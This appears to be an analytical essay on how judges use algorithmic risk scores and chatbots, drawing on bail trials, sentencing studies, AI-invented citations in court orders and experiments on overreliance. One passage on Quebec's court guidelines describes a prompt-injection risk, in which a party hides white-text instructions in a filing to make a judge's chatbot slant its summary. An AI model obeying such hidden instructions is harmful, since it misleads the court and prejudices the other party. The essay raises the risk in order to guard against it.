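It is hard to compare a judge's predictions with a tool's because no one can see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2018 study of bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Cases in the study's data went to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. A lenient judge's records therefore show how many defendants behave well when released, among those a strict judge would have jailed.

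Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 14 miss court. An algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, seven of whom missed court, according to the records. If the lenient judge had jailed those ten too, she would have released 80 people, as the strict judge did, but only 11 would have missed court instead of 14. This method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried various assumptions about them.

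In simulations where an algorithm chose whom to release, either crime fell by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court. Racial disparities fell too. No judge used the algorithm, and the figures assume that a court would follow all its choices. The algorithm was also a modern machine-learning model, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one such model in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

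The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky people facing minor charges and to treat safe people facing serious charges as dangerous. A model that only imitated the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. This fits the usual explanation of why formulas beat experts, which is that a model of a judge applies her opinions without being affected by fatigue.

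These judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or reoffend, so Kleinberg and colleagues could fairly count jailing a low-risk defendant as a mistake. The same decision might not be a mistake where judges may also consider punishment or mercy.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in bail, and the defence wanted him released on his promise to return. The court commissioner, who does a judge's job at such hearings, called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and release him. The commissioner relied on the score, quite possibly sensibly, since even a mediocre score can help settle a close case. But nobody can tell from one hearing what the commissioner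 would have done without it.

The county ran a randomised trial to find out. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the commissioner the PSA if the case number was even and withheld it if odd. The interim results cover 1,891 people. Imai and colleagues report the decisions and outcomes, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the decisions with the PSA's recommendations.

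| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released without cash bail | 705 | 705 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when the commissioner had *not* seen it, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as how often judges who saw the PSA followed it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by a further 5.6 percentage points, removing about one disagreement in five. Some of those changes led to bail and others to release, and they roughly cancelled out.

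To test whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and setting bail for someone who would not have committed one if released. Court records show only the first kind. But because staff assigned the PSA at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. The court either releases each of these people or sets bail for them, so if the share of all defendants rightly released is one percentage point higher in one group, the share given needless bail should be about one point lower.

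In the interim data, the share of defendants who were released and committed no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share who were released and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total errors therefore fell by less than 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues rightly report no significant improvement, but the interim data are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

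They also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. It would have made more errors about missed court dates and violent crime than the commissioner did with or without the PSA, especially by setting needless bail. This suggests that the overrides were sound, but the result depends on treating needless bail and failing to set bail for someone who then offends or misses court as equally bad. A man with a 40% chance of committing a new crime probably won't commit one, so setting bail for him will usually count as an error, even though a county might reasonably want it. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations looked unnecessarily severe unless new crimes were considered harmful enough, which is a judgment for the county rather than statisticians.

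### When bail itself does little

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of the full trial. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. Yet new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness. In January 2020, four years before these results were reported, the county started printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

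Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference to how defendants behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if the court set bail.

If so, even a good score could hardly have changed the outcomes. If the PSA changed the decision in 5.6% of cases, and the behaviour of 5% of those defendants depended on bail, it would have changed the behaviour of about 3 defendants in every 1,000, some for better and some for worse.

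Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Two men may both have a 60% risk of missing court, but one would turn up if he had $500 at stake, while the other, who drinks heavily and forgets what day it is, would miss court either way. Bail could even make things worse, for instance if a defendant steals to pay it.

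The same paper reports data from a second trial, in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They set cash bail when the PSA recommended release in 52.7% of all cases without the tool and 46.1% with it. The published shares imply that overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. That is nearly the same change as in Wisconsin, although the Utah judges started out disagreeing with the tool far more often and in the opposite direction.

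### Virginia's judges and young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores to recommend which nonviolent offenders could avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for this recommendation. These offenders are nearly identical, so any difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

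The judges therefore paid attention to the tool, but they still sent more than half of the people it recommended sparing to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders whom the policy covered with those it didn't, before and after it began. Sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but the overall rate of imprisonment stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the version they published in 2024, they also found no detectable gain in public safety.

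Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

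A judge may agree that a 19-year-old with a high risk score will probably reoffend, and still spare him because she thinks someone his age deserves another chance. If he does reoffend, her decision counts as under-reliance on the score when measured by prediction alone, but that measure assumes that preventing crime was her only aim. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that studies such as Kleinberg and colleagues' exaggerate how often judges predict badly. The objection is weaker where the law tells judges to consider only risk, though those judges may also hesitate to jail teenagers.

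Some overrides were harder to defend. Across the state, the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where judges responded to the scores most. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A tool whose labels mean the same for everyone can still lead to unequal treatment if judges overlook high scores more readily for some defendants than for others.

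### Who overrides well

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, covered 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm. Some did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm didn't use, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless.

The successful judges seemed to use some of these facts. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict trouble particularly well. The algorithm lacked this information, so overriding it only for new information doesn't guarantee good overrides if the information isn't also predictive.

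This is some of the best evidence for the second position, that people can learn when to depart from a tool, because it comes from judges doing their ordinary work. It is also evidence against applying that position to every judge. The study covered only 62 judges, so the differences between the two groups are only suggestive. A court using the finding would have to count each judge's good and bad overrides.

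### Considering a score without relying on it

The best-known legal dispute over risk scores began in 2013, when police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

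Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process, partly because COMPAS scored him based on how a group of other people had behaved. He also could not check how it had weighed the facts about him, because its owner keeps that secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claims in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider such a score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence and they explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court also required a written warning about the tool's limits, and experimenters have since tested that warning.

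Loomis's complaint that the score judged him by a group is weaker than his complaint that the formula was secret. A judge who thinks that men with long records usually reoffend is also judging a man by a group, and Loomis could not have seen how much weight she gave each factor. But he could have responded to her reasons, which he could not do with a secret formula.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. If reliance means acting on a system's output, this distinction is hard to keep. Suppose a judge sentences a man to six years after reading his score. She had no need to read it if she would have given him six years anyway, but if she would have given him five, she relied on the score for the sixth year, whatever other factors she lists.

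A risk score can change a sentence even when other factors independently support that sentence, because a judge could usually justify more than one sentence for the same crime. For the Virginia offenders on either side of the cutoff, judges could presumably have defended either the shorter sentences or the longer ones, yet the recommendation made a difference of about 23%. Researchers can find such an effect by comparing hundreds of cases, but neither Loomis nor an appeal court could find it in his case alone.

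### Whether judges rely too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Judges often override the scores, which have modest effects at most on their decisions, and in Virginia those effects shrank over time. This is good evidence that judges do not simply obey the scores. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time, whereas in Wisconsin, showing judges the PSA removed only about one in five of their disagreements with it. A bare number from 1 to 6 may be less persuasive than a chatbot's explanation. A judge also hears two lawyers argue opposite sides and has decided many similar cases before.

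But a small average effect doesn't rule out over-reliance in particular cases. In Wisconsin the PSA reduced releases by 13 percentage points among defendants with a score of 5. If following the tool would have produced more needless bail than the commissioner's own judgement, some of those defendants may have had to find money for bail because the commissioner deferred to a worse predictor. Others may have been given bail that a better commissioner would have set anyway. The trial can't show how many defendants were in each group.

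The evidence doesn't show that judges use scores well either. Small effects could mean that judges rightly override bad advice, that the tools add little to what judges already know, or that judges ignore useful advice. The studies suggest some of each. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges overrode the advice well and others did so badly. In Dane County, the scores barely distinguished people who would miss court from people who wouldn't. Judges probably don't ignore the advice completely, since decisions in Wisconsin, Utah and Virginia all moved towards the recommendations. But Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation suggests that judges with a better tool could improve their decisions a lot by following it more closely.

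Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the Wisconsin trial "reasonably powered" and infer from its null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. Their conclusion holds for the PSA as this county used it. But a trial with 1,891 cases has a good chance of detecting a change in new crime only if it is about 6 percentage points or more. A tool that alters one decision in 18 is unlikely to have an effect that large.

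### A trial that could tell the explanations apart

A more informative trial would give judges no score in some cases, the court's existing score in others and a more accurate score in the rest. If the existing score is the problem, decisions should improve only with the more accurate one. If judges neglect good advice, even the more accurate score will change few decisions, and following it every time would produce fewer errors than the judges make. If their overrides are sound, judges who are free to depart from the more accurate score should make fewer errors than they would by always following it.

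In a random half of the cases, judges would also write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. Whenever they overrode the score, they would give a short reason. These reasons would help distinguish judges who think a young man will turn up for court from those who think he won't but deserves another chance, although some judges would misstate their reasons.

The trial would need many judges, with cases assigned to them at random, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' data, so that outcomes from lenient judges' cases could fill in some of the missing ones. It might also be better to randomise which judges get the tool, rather than which cases. In Dane County the same commissioners decided cases with and without the PSA, and someone who has seen hundreds of scores may start to assess cases the way the tool does even when no score is shown. This would make the tool's effect look smaller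 than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' own biases could change the effect such a trial measures.

Researchers would need about 7,700 cases in each group, and more if they randomised judges, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new crime from 28% to 26%. If bail affects as few people as Danser and colleagues estimate, even that many cases would not be enough, because a perfect score can't improve outcomes that the judge's decision doesn't change. The researchers would do better to test the score on a decision that has more effect on what defendants do, such as whether to hold someone in jail without bail or whom to phone the day before their hearing.

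## What happens when judges use chatbots

A chatbot will answer whatever a judge asks, from which earlier cases support a ruling to how she should word it, while a risk score covers only one question about a defendant. A county can count how often "high risk" defendants miss court, but a judge has no similar count to show how likely a chatbot is to be right about a point of Mississippi education law. She can also paste the chatbot's answer into her judgment, where it becomes the court's own account of the facts or the law.

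An invented case is fairly easy to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look it up. A slanted summary is harder to catch because every statement in it may be true. For example, a summary might say that a man missed three hearings but omit that he was in another county's jail at the time. A judge who reads only that summary will think worse of him.

Asking a chatbot to check its own work doesn't solve the problem of invented citations. ITWeb describes a South African case, *Mavundla v MEC*, in which a party's lawyers cited nine cases and the judge could find only two. The judge entered one of the missing citations into ChatGPT, which wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant.

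### The Mississippi order

Teachers, students and parents asked a federal court to block a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which briefly stops officials from enforcing a law. The order named people who weren't parties to the case, cited declarations by people who didn't exist or had never taken part, and misquoted the law. It also stated that the law had already ended several programmes that apparently didn't exist.

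Wingate (2025) explained in a letter answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, to compile public information about the case for a draft. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review and a citation check, but this one went onto the public record without either.

The skipped review explains the errors in the first order but not the one in the second. The state's lawyers pointed out errors, and Wingate replaced the order three days after its date. The replacement still cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which doesn't seem to exist. Wingate's staff had apparently fixed the mistakes the state complained about without checking everything else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025), a post on a well-known blog by law professors,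 pointed out the false citation within days. Wingate still made the replacement order part of a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for longer. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted in HotAir's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the false citation came to light at oral argument. That was 13 months after the blog post.

It was harder to tell whether the false material had affected the decision. Wingate had called the errors "clerical", meaning that nobody had confirmed certain information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong. Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed Wingate.

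In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, set aside the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and sent the case to a different judge. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the court's reasons at length. The court said Judge Wingate had cut the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. It reasoned that the ruling needed new support if those facts had mattered, and that it was odd to have included them otherwise. The court also thought a judge in his position would be tempted to prove he had been right all along.

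The Fifth Circuit had other complaints that may have nothing to do with AI. It found that Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims with "barely a glance" at the state's arguments, which judges could do before they had chatbots. It also blamed the misuse of the law on him "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent". The case is therefore strong evidence that checking failed twice, but it does little to show that Perplexity changed the result.

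### Oklahoma and Quebec

An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator from the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An order he drafted cited two cases that don't exist. He wrote it himself rather than relying on a clerk's draft, and looking up either case would have exposed the problem. He is now under investigation for misconduct.

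In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited decisions that don't seem to exist. National's *Where's the source for this?* says the judgment, in a commercial fraud case, was for more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed, alleging that it relies on fake decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has established that a chatbot was involved, but if the defendants are right, whoever prepared or reviewed the judgment failed to look up the decisions it cites.

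A second Quebec case is better documented, but the decision-maker was a private arbitrator. An association of residential care providers and one of its members sought about $1.2 million in back payments from the health service, and in August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed their claim as too late. According to Gowling WLG, he cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which exist, as well as a real decision that didn't support his point.

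Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) explains that he held the arbitrator had given up his role as decision-maker by relying on AI-generated reasons. The parties had chosen him for his expertise and were entitled to a decision from him. A legal error alone would not have been grounds for annulment, since courts in Quebec don't correct arbitrators' legal errors. Administrative Law Matters notes that the court still considered it appropriate for decision-makers to get drafting help from clerks and colleagues.

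The arbitrator disputed this account in a comment under Droit-inc's article. He said that he had written the whole award himself and that the references came after his reasoning was complete. If so, the chatbot didn't affect who won. The award would still have misled the losing side, who would have looked for authorities that didn't exist and had played no part in the decision. That should matter a lot to anyone who thinks a losing party is owed the real reasons, though it might not much bother people who care only about accurate outcomes.

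### When the mistake starts with a lawyer

Most invented citations come from the people arguing cases, not from judges. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that by 4 November 2026, one database had 284 Canadian decisions in which a court noted a problem with someone's use of AI, and that in 230 of them someone had cited decisions that don't exist. About 83% of the decisions examined involved people without a lawyer. Cases where the court didn't notice the problem or didn't write about it aren't counted.

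Courts punish lawyers for such mistakes, though often lightly. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that, eight months before its ruling on Wingate, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that she had largely written with AI and hadn't verified. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) describes a worse case in New Mexico. A defence lawyer appealing his client's murder conviction filed a brief containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up, and the state's Supreme Court fined him and held him in contempt. Finding these inventions required comparing the brief with the trial record, since looking up case names would not have exposed them.

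When a lawyer files a false citation, the other side and the judge can catch it before anyone rules on it. A judge's order already has legal force, and only the parties and a higher court are likely to check it. A party without a lawyer might not know how. Grassley had also questioned Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey whose law school intern had used AI. Neals and Wingate both withdrew their opinions after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

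A judge can also adopt a lawyer's mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes a murder case in which the trial court refused a new trial after the prosecutor submitted a draft of the order. Georgia's chief justice said the final order cited at least five cases that don't exist and at least five more that don't support the points they were cited for. When the prosecutor said the court had revised her draft, the chief justice replied that the nonexistent cases had been in her first brief. The trial judge may never have used a chatbot, in which case a rule against judges using them would not have prevented the error.

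Judges can't assume that a well-written brief is a careful one. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, told an interviewer that people without lawyers now file clearer and better organised documents, but also more false citations. She considers an invented citation more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate (Vernier 2026, *L'IA et les tribunaux*). Her court may now have to check every citation in a document, which takes judges' time away from the arguments.

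### Testing chatbots on judges' work

Failures like these don't show how often chatbots help judges, since nobody reports on a citation that turns out to be correct. Experiments could measure this, but the best known one tested a language model in place of a judge. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and in how sympathetic the defendant was.

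The human judges responded to sympathy but not detectably to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran changed GPT-4o's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but this didn't work.

The experiment measured what changed the decisions and had no correct answers to score them against, so whether GPT-4o did better depends on what one wants from an appeal judge. People who want judges to follow precedent will prefer GPT-4o's decisions. Those who value mercy may not, although the case for mercy is stronger in sentencing than in deciding whether a conviction was lawful. GPT-4o is also an old model now. More importantly, nobody in the experiment received its advice, so the results bear on Volokh's proposal for a machine judge but don't show whether a human judge would decide better after consulting a chatbot.

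*Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (Law Times, 2026) describes a pilot project that gave Quebec Superior Court judges specially built AI tools and extensive training. Of the participants, 84% found AI compatible with their role and 89% wanted to keep using it. These figures reflect the judges' opinions, and a judge who didn't notice that a summary was slanted would presumably be satisfied with it too.

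The most convincing use of a chatbot in these cases was on a question with a checkable answer. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, which ITWeb also describes, a South African man who had fallen behind on his car payments said that his bank had failed to credit some of them. The judge asked ChatGPT to match his payment records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment, and reported checking the result. A judge can check that kind of answer against the ledger, but has no such record for checking an answer about whether a witness is credible.

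Another approach is to consult the chatbot last. According to JetStream, an American judge named Rodriguez finished writing an opinion and then ran the same evidence through AI to compare its analysis with his own. The AI could not have shaped the opinion he had already written, but it might have shown him something he had missed. Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal recommends this order. He told a webinar audience that people who start with AI understand the problem less well, while those who use it to check their own work improve it. However, judges who consult AI last may give good advice too little weight, if they are anything like the people who estimated the direction of moving dots.

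An experiment on slanted summaries would be more useful than another contest between judges and machines. Researchers could give one group of judges a full case file, a second group an accurate and balanced summary, and a third group a summary that contains no false statements but omits one fact helpful to the defendant. If the third group ruled against the defendant more often than the others, the omission would be the likely cause. The researchers could then let some judges open the full file after reading the summary, and count how many found the missing fact. They would count a decision as correct if it took account of that fact, whatever the verdict.

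### What courts allow

Quebec's four levels of court adopted joint rules in August 2026. The *La Presse* report had given the work some urgency, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advises judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome or writing the reasons. They may consider using it to correct the language of their own texts (but not draft judgments), put facts they have already chosen in chronological order, find information in a particular document, or produce a strictly descriptive summary. They have to check everything against the source. The document describes its guidelines as recommendations, though one passage says judges must not use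 AI to determine the outcome or formulate the reasons.

The guidelines mainly take the fourth position. They describe judging as an exclusively human act and forbid judges to delegate any part of a decision to generative AI, however sophisticated it is. They also state that AI is not accountable to anyone and that a judge can't blame it for an error, which is closer to the third position. An optional checklist at the end covers whether the judge worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Someone who holds the second position would also want this, because the judge could then compare the tool's answer with her own.

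The guidelines allow AI to help describe evidence, but only the judge may choose what is relevant. This distinction is the hardest to apply because any summary has to leave something out, and deciding what to leave out is partly a decision about relevance. Suppose a witness testifies for six hours and a chatbot summarizes the testimony in 40 statements. If the judge needs three minutes to check each statement against the recording, she can check them all in two hours. She will find any false statements, but she won't learn that the summary omits the witness's admission that it was dark unless she remembers the testimony or listens to all six hours again. The guidelines acknowledge that checking can cancel out the time a tool saves. A summary therefore seems safest as a reminder of evidence the judge has already heard.

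The guidelines also warn that a document from one of the parties may contain hidden instructions to the chatbot. For example, a lawyer could add an instruction to stress the weaknesses in the other side's case, in white text that a judge reading the printed page would not see.

England and Wales take a more welcoming approach. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, says AI should "support but not replace" judicial decision-making, with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement is for the senior judges and officials who decide which tools the courts adopt. Individual judges have separate guidance, which the judiciary last updated in October 2025.

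This matches the fourth position on who makes the decision, but otherwise resembles the second, because testing can show which tools are good enough for which tasks. The two sets of rules could therefore treat the same product differently. If a program that picks out the most relevant passages from 5,000 pages of evidence did well in tests, it might count as support in England but would still be off limits in Quebec, because choosing what is relevant is the judge's job.

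South Africa's judges are still finalising a policy on AI, ITWeb reports, but Judge Ingrid Opperman has distinguished between getting help from AI and letting it decide a case or act as "verifier of last instance". Her second category usefully includes a judge who drafts everything herself and then asks a chatbot whether her citations are real.

None of these courts takes the first position, that judges should defer to whichever predictor has the better record. Under that position, judges would have little reason to defer to chatbots, because nobody has compiled a record of how often chatbots answer judges' questions correctly.

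A ban on using AI for reasoning might not have prevented the most obvious errors in Mississippi. Those errors involved the names of the parties, the wording of the law and the contents of the declarations, which are all descriptive material that even Quebec would let a judge prepare with AI as long as she checked it. Wingate's chambers already had a rule that someone should check. He has since added a review of every draft by a second clerk, and his staff now print out each case they cite and attach it to the final draft, which makes it harder to cite a case that doesn't exist.

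## Which safeguards reduce excessive reliance

Judge Wingate's staff now print out every cited case, which guards against invented cases without discouraging anyone from citing real ones. Most safeguards against overreliance on an adviser are less selective. They can make people doubt right advice as well as wrong advice, so they prevent some mistakes but cause others.

A safeguard clearly works if people accept less wrong advice and just as much right advice. If they accept less of both, whether it helps depends on how far each falls and how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the person. In the 100 made-up cases, the tool is right in twice as many disagreements as the judge, so the safeguard helps only if the share of wrong advice she accepts falls more than twice as far as the share of right advice she accepts.

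### Stated confidence

A tool can help people decide when to doubt it by showing a confidence level for each answer. If its low-confidence answers are wrong more often, a judge can reserve her scepticism for those answers. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the stated confidence is misleading.

The 184 participants, all members of the general public, worked through 20 logic puzzles online. For each puzzle they chose one of five answers, saw a suggestion that seemed to come from an AI, and then answered again. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right. Each suggestion was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Eight had a label that matched their accuracy, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. Seven had the opposite label, and the other five had medium confidence.

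Fregosi and colleagues report people's responses as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| Confidence shown | Right at first, but wrong after wrong advice | Wrong at first, and still wrong after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 35% |
| Medium | 7% | 59% |
| Low | 12% | 86% |

High confidence led people into errors, and low confidence led them to reject correct advice. The puzzles differed from row to row and everyone saw them in the same order, so the puzzles may explain some of the differences, but the gap between 35% and 86% is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

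Suppose the judge in the 100 cases responded to labels in the same way. If the labels always fitted, she would accept 65% of the right advice and 12% of the wrong advice and score about 82, though she could have scored 90 by always following the labels. If they never fitted, she would accept 14% of the right advice and 32% of the wrong advice and score just under 70, slightly worse than without the tool. A court that wants to show judges a tool's confidence should therefore test whether the confidence labels fit the advice, as well as testing the tool itself.

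Every participant saw labels, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than no labels. Raees and Papangelis include displaying a tool's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but they cite only one study for this.

Participants also rated confident suggestions as more useful, at 2.48 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.87 for low-confidence ones. Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to make its chatbot sound confident. Exaggeration isn't always harmful. Fregosi and colleagues mention work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. That could happen if people had been giving good advice too little weight, but overstating confidence would also make the AI's mistakes more persuasive.

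### Explanations

An explanation can give people something to check. If a judge learns that a defendant's score is high because he missed three hearings, she can look up the hearings. But an explanation is also an argument for the answer, and people may find it convincing without checking anything.

The best-known evidence is Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which includes the law school admission questions mentioned earlier. In two other tasks, online workers decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. About 100 people took part in each version of each task, and the AI was roughly as accurate as they were. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the law questions, one of the researchers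 wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Both groups used the AI fairly well, since they scored higher than the AI alone (84%) and people working alone (82%).

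The overall scores combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer led people to accept it more often, which made them more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations seemed to help when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

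The researchers also tried having the AI highlight the best evidence for both answers when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended. But doubting an answer helps only if a person can then find a better one, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

People liked some of these explanations anyway. In the beer review task, 70% of participants who saw two-sided explanations with highlights chosen by a researcher called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that relies on user surveys could therefore add a feature that doesn't improve users' decisions.

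Chatbots can now write fluent explanations of any length, but this doesn't seem to have solved the problem of excessive reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that the features of an explanation that predicted whether the AI was right differed from those that made people trust it.

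*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people who saw an explanation of an AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was almost identical, between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and they reported relying on the AI about equally. Self-reported reliance is only a rough guide to how often people follow advice, so it is weaker evidence than a count of their decisions.

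Explanations don't reliably prevent under-reliance either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which some people kept rejecting a model's predictions, even though the model was much more accurate than they were and its predictions came with explanations.

An explanation is probably most useful when it makes the advice easier to check. A judge can verify "He missed a hearing on 4 March (page 12 of the file)" in a minute. If the explanation is instead "His history suggests a pattern of unreliability", she has nothing to look up, even though it sounds like a reason.

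### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without thinking about them, a designer can try to make them think, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs, which required people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. The researchers compared the three forced-effort designs, as a group, with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. They found no significant differences among the three forced-effort designs.

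| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Requiring people to put in effort clearly made them less likely to accept wrong advice. But people given wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

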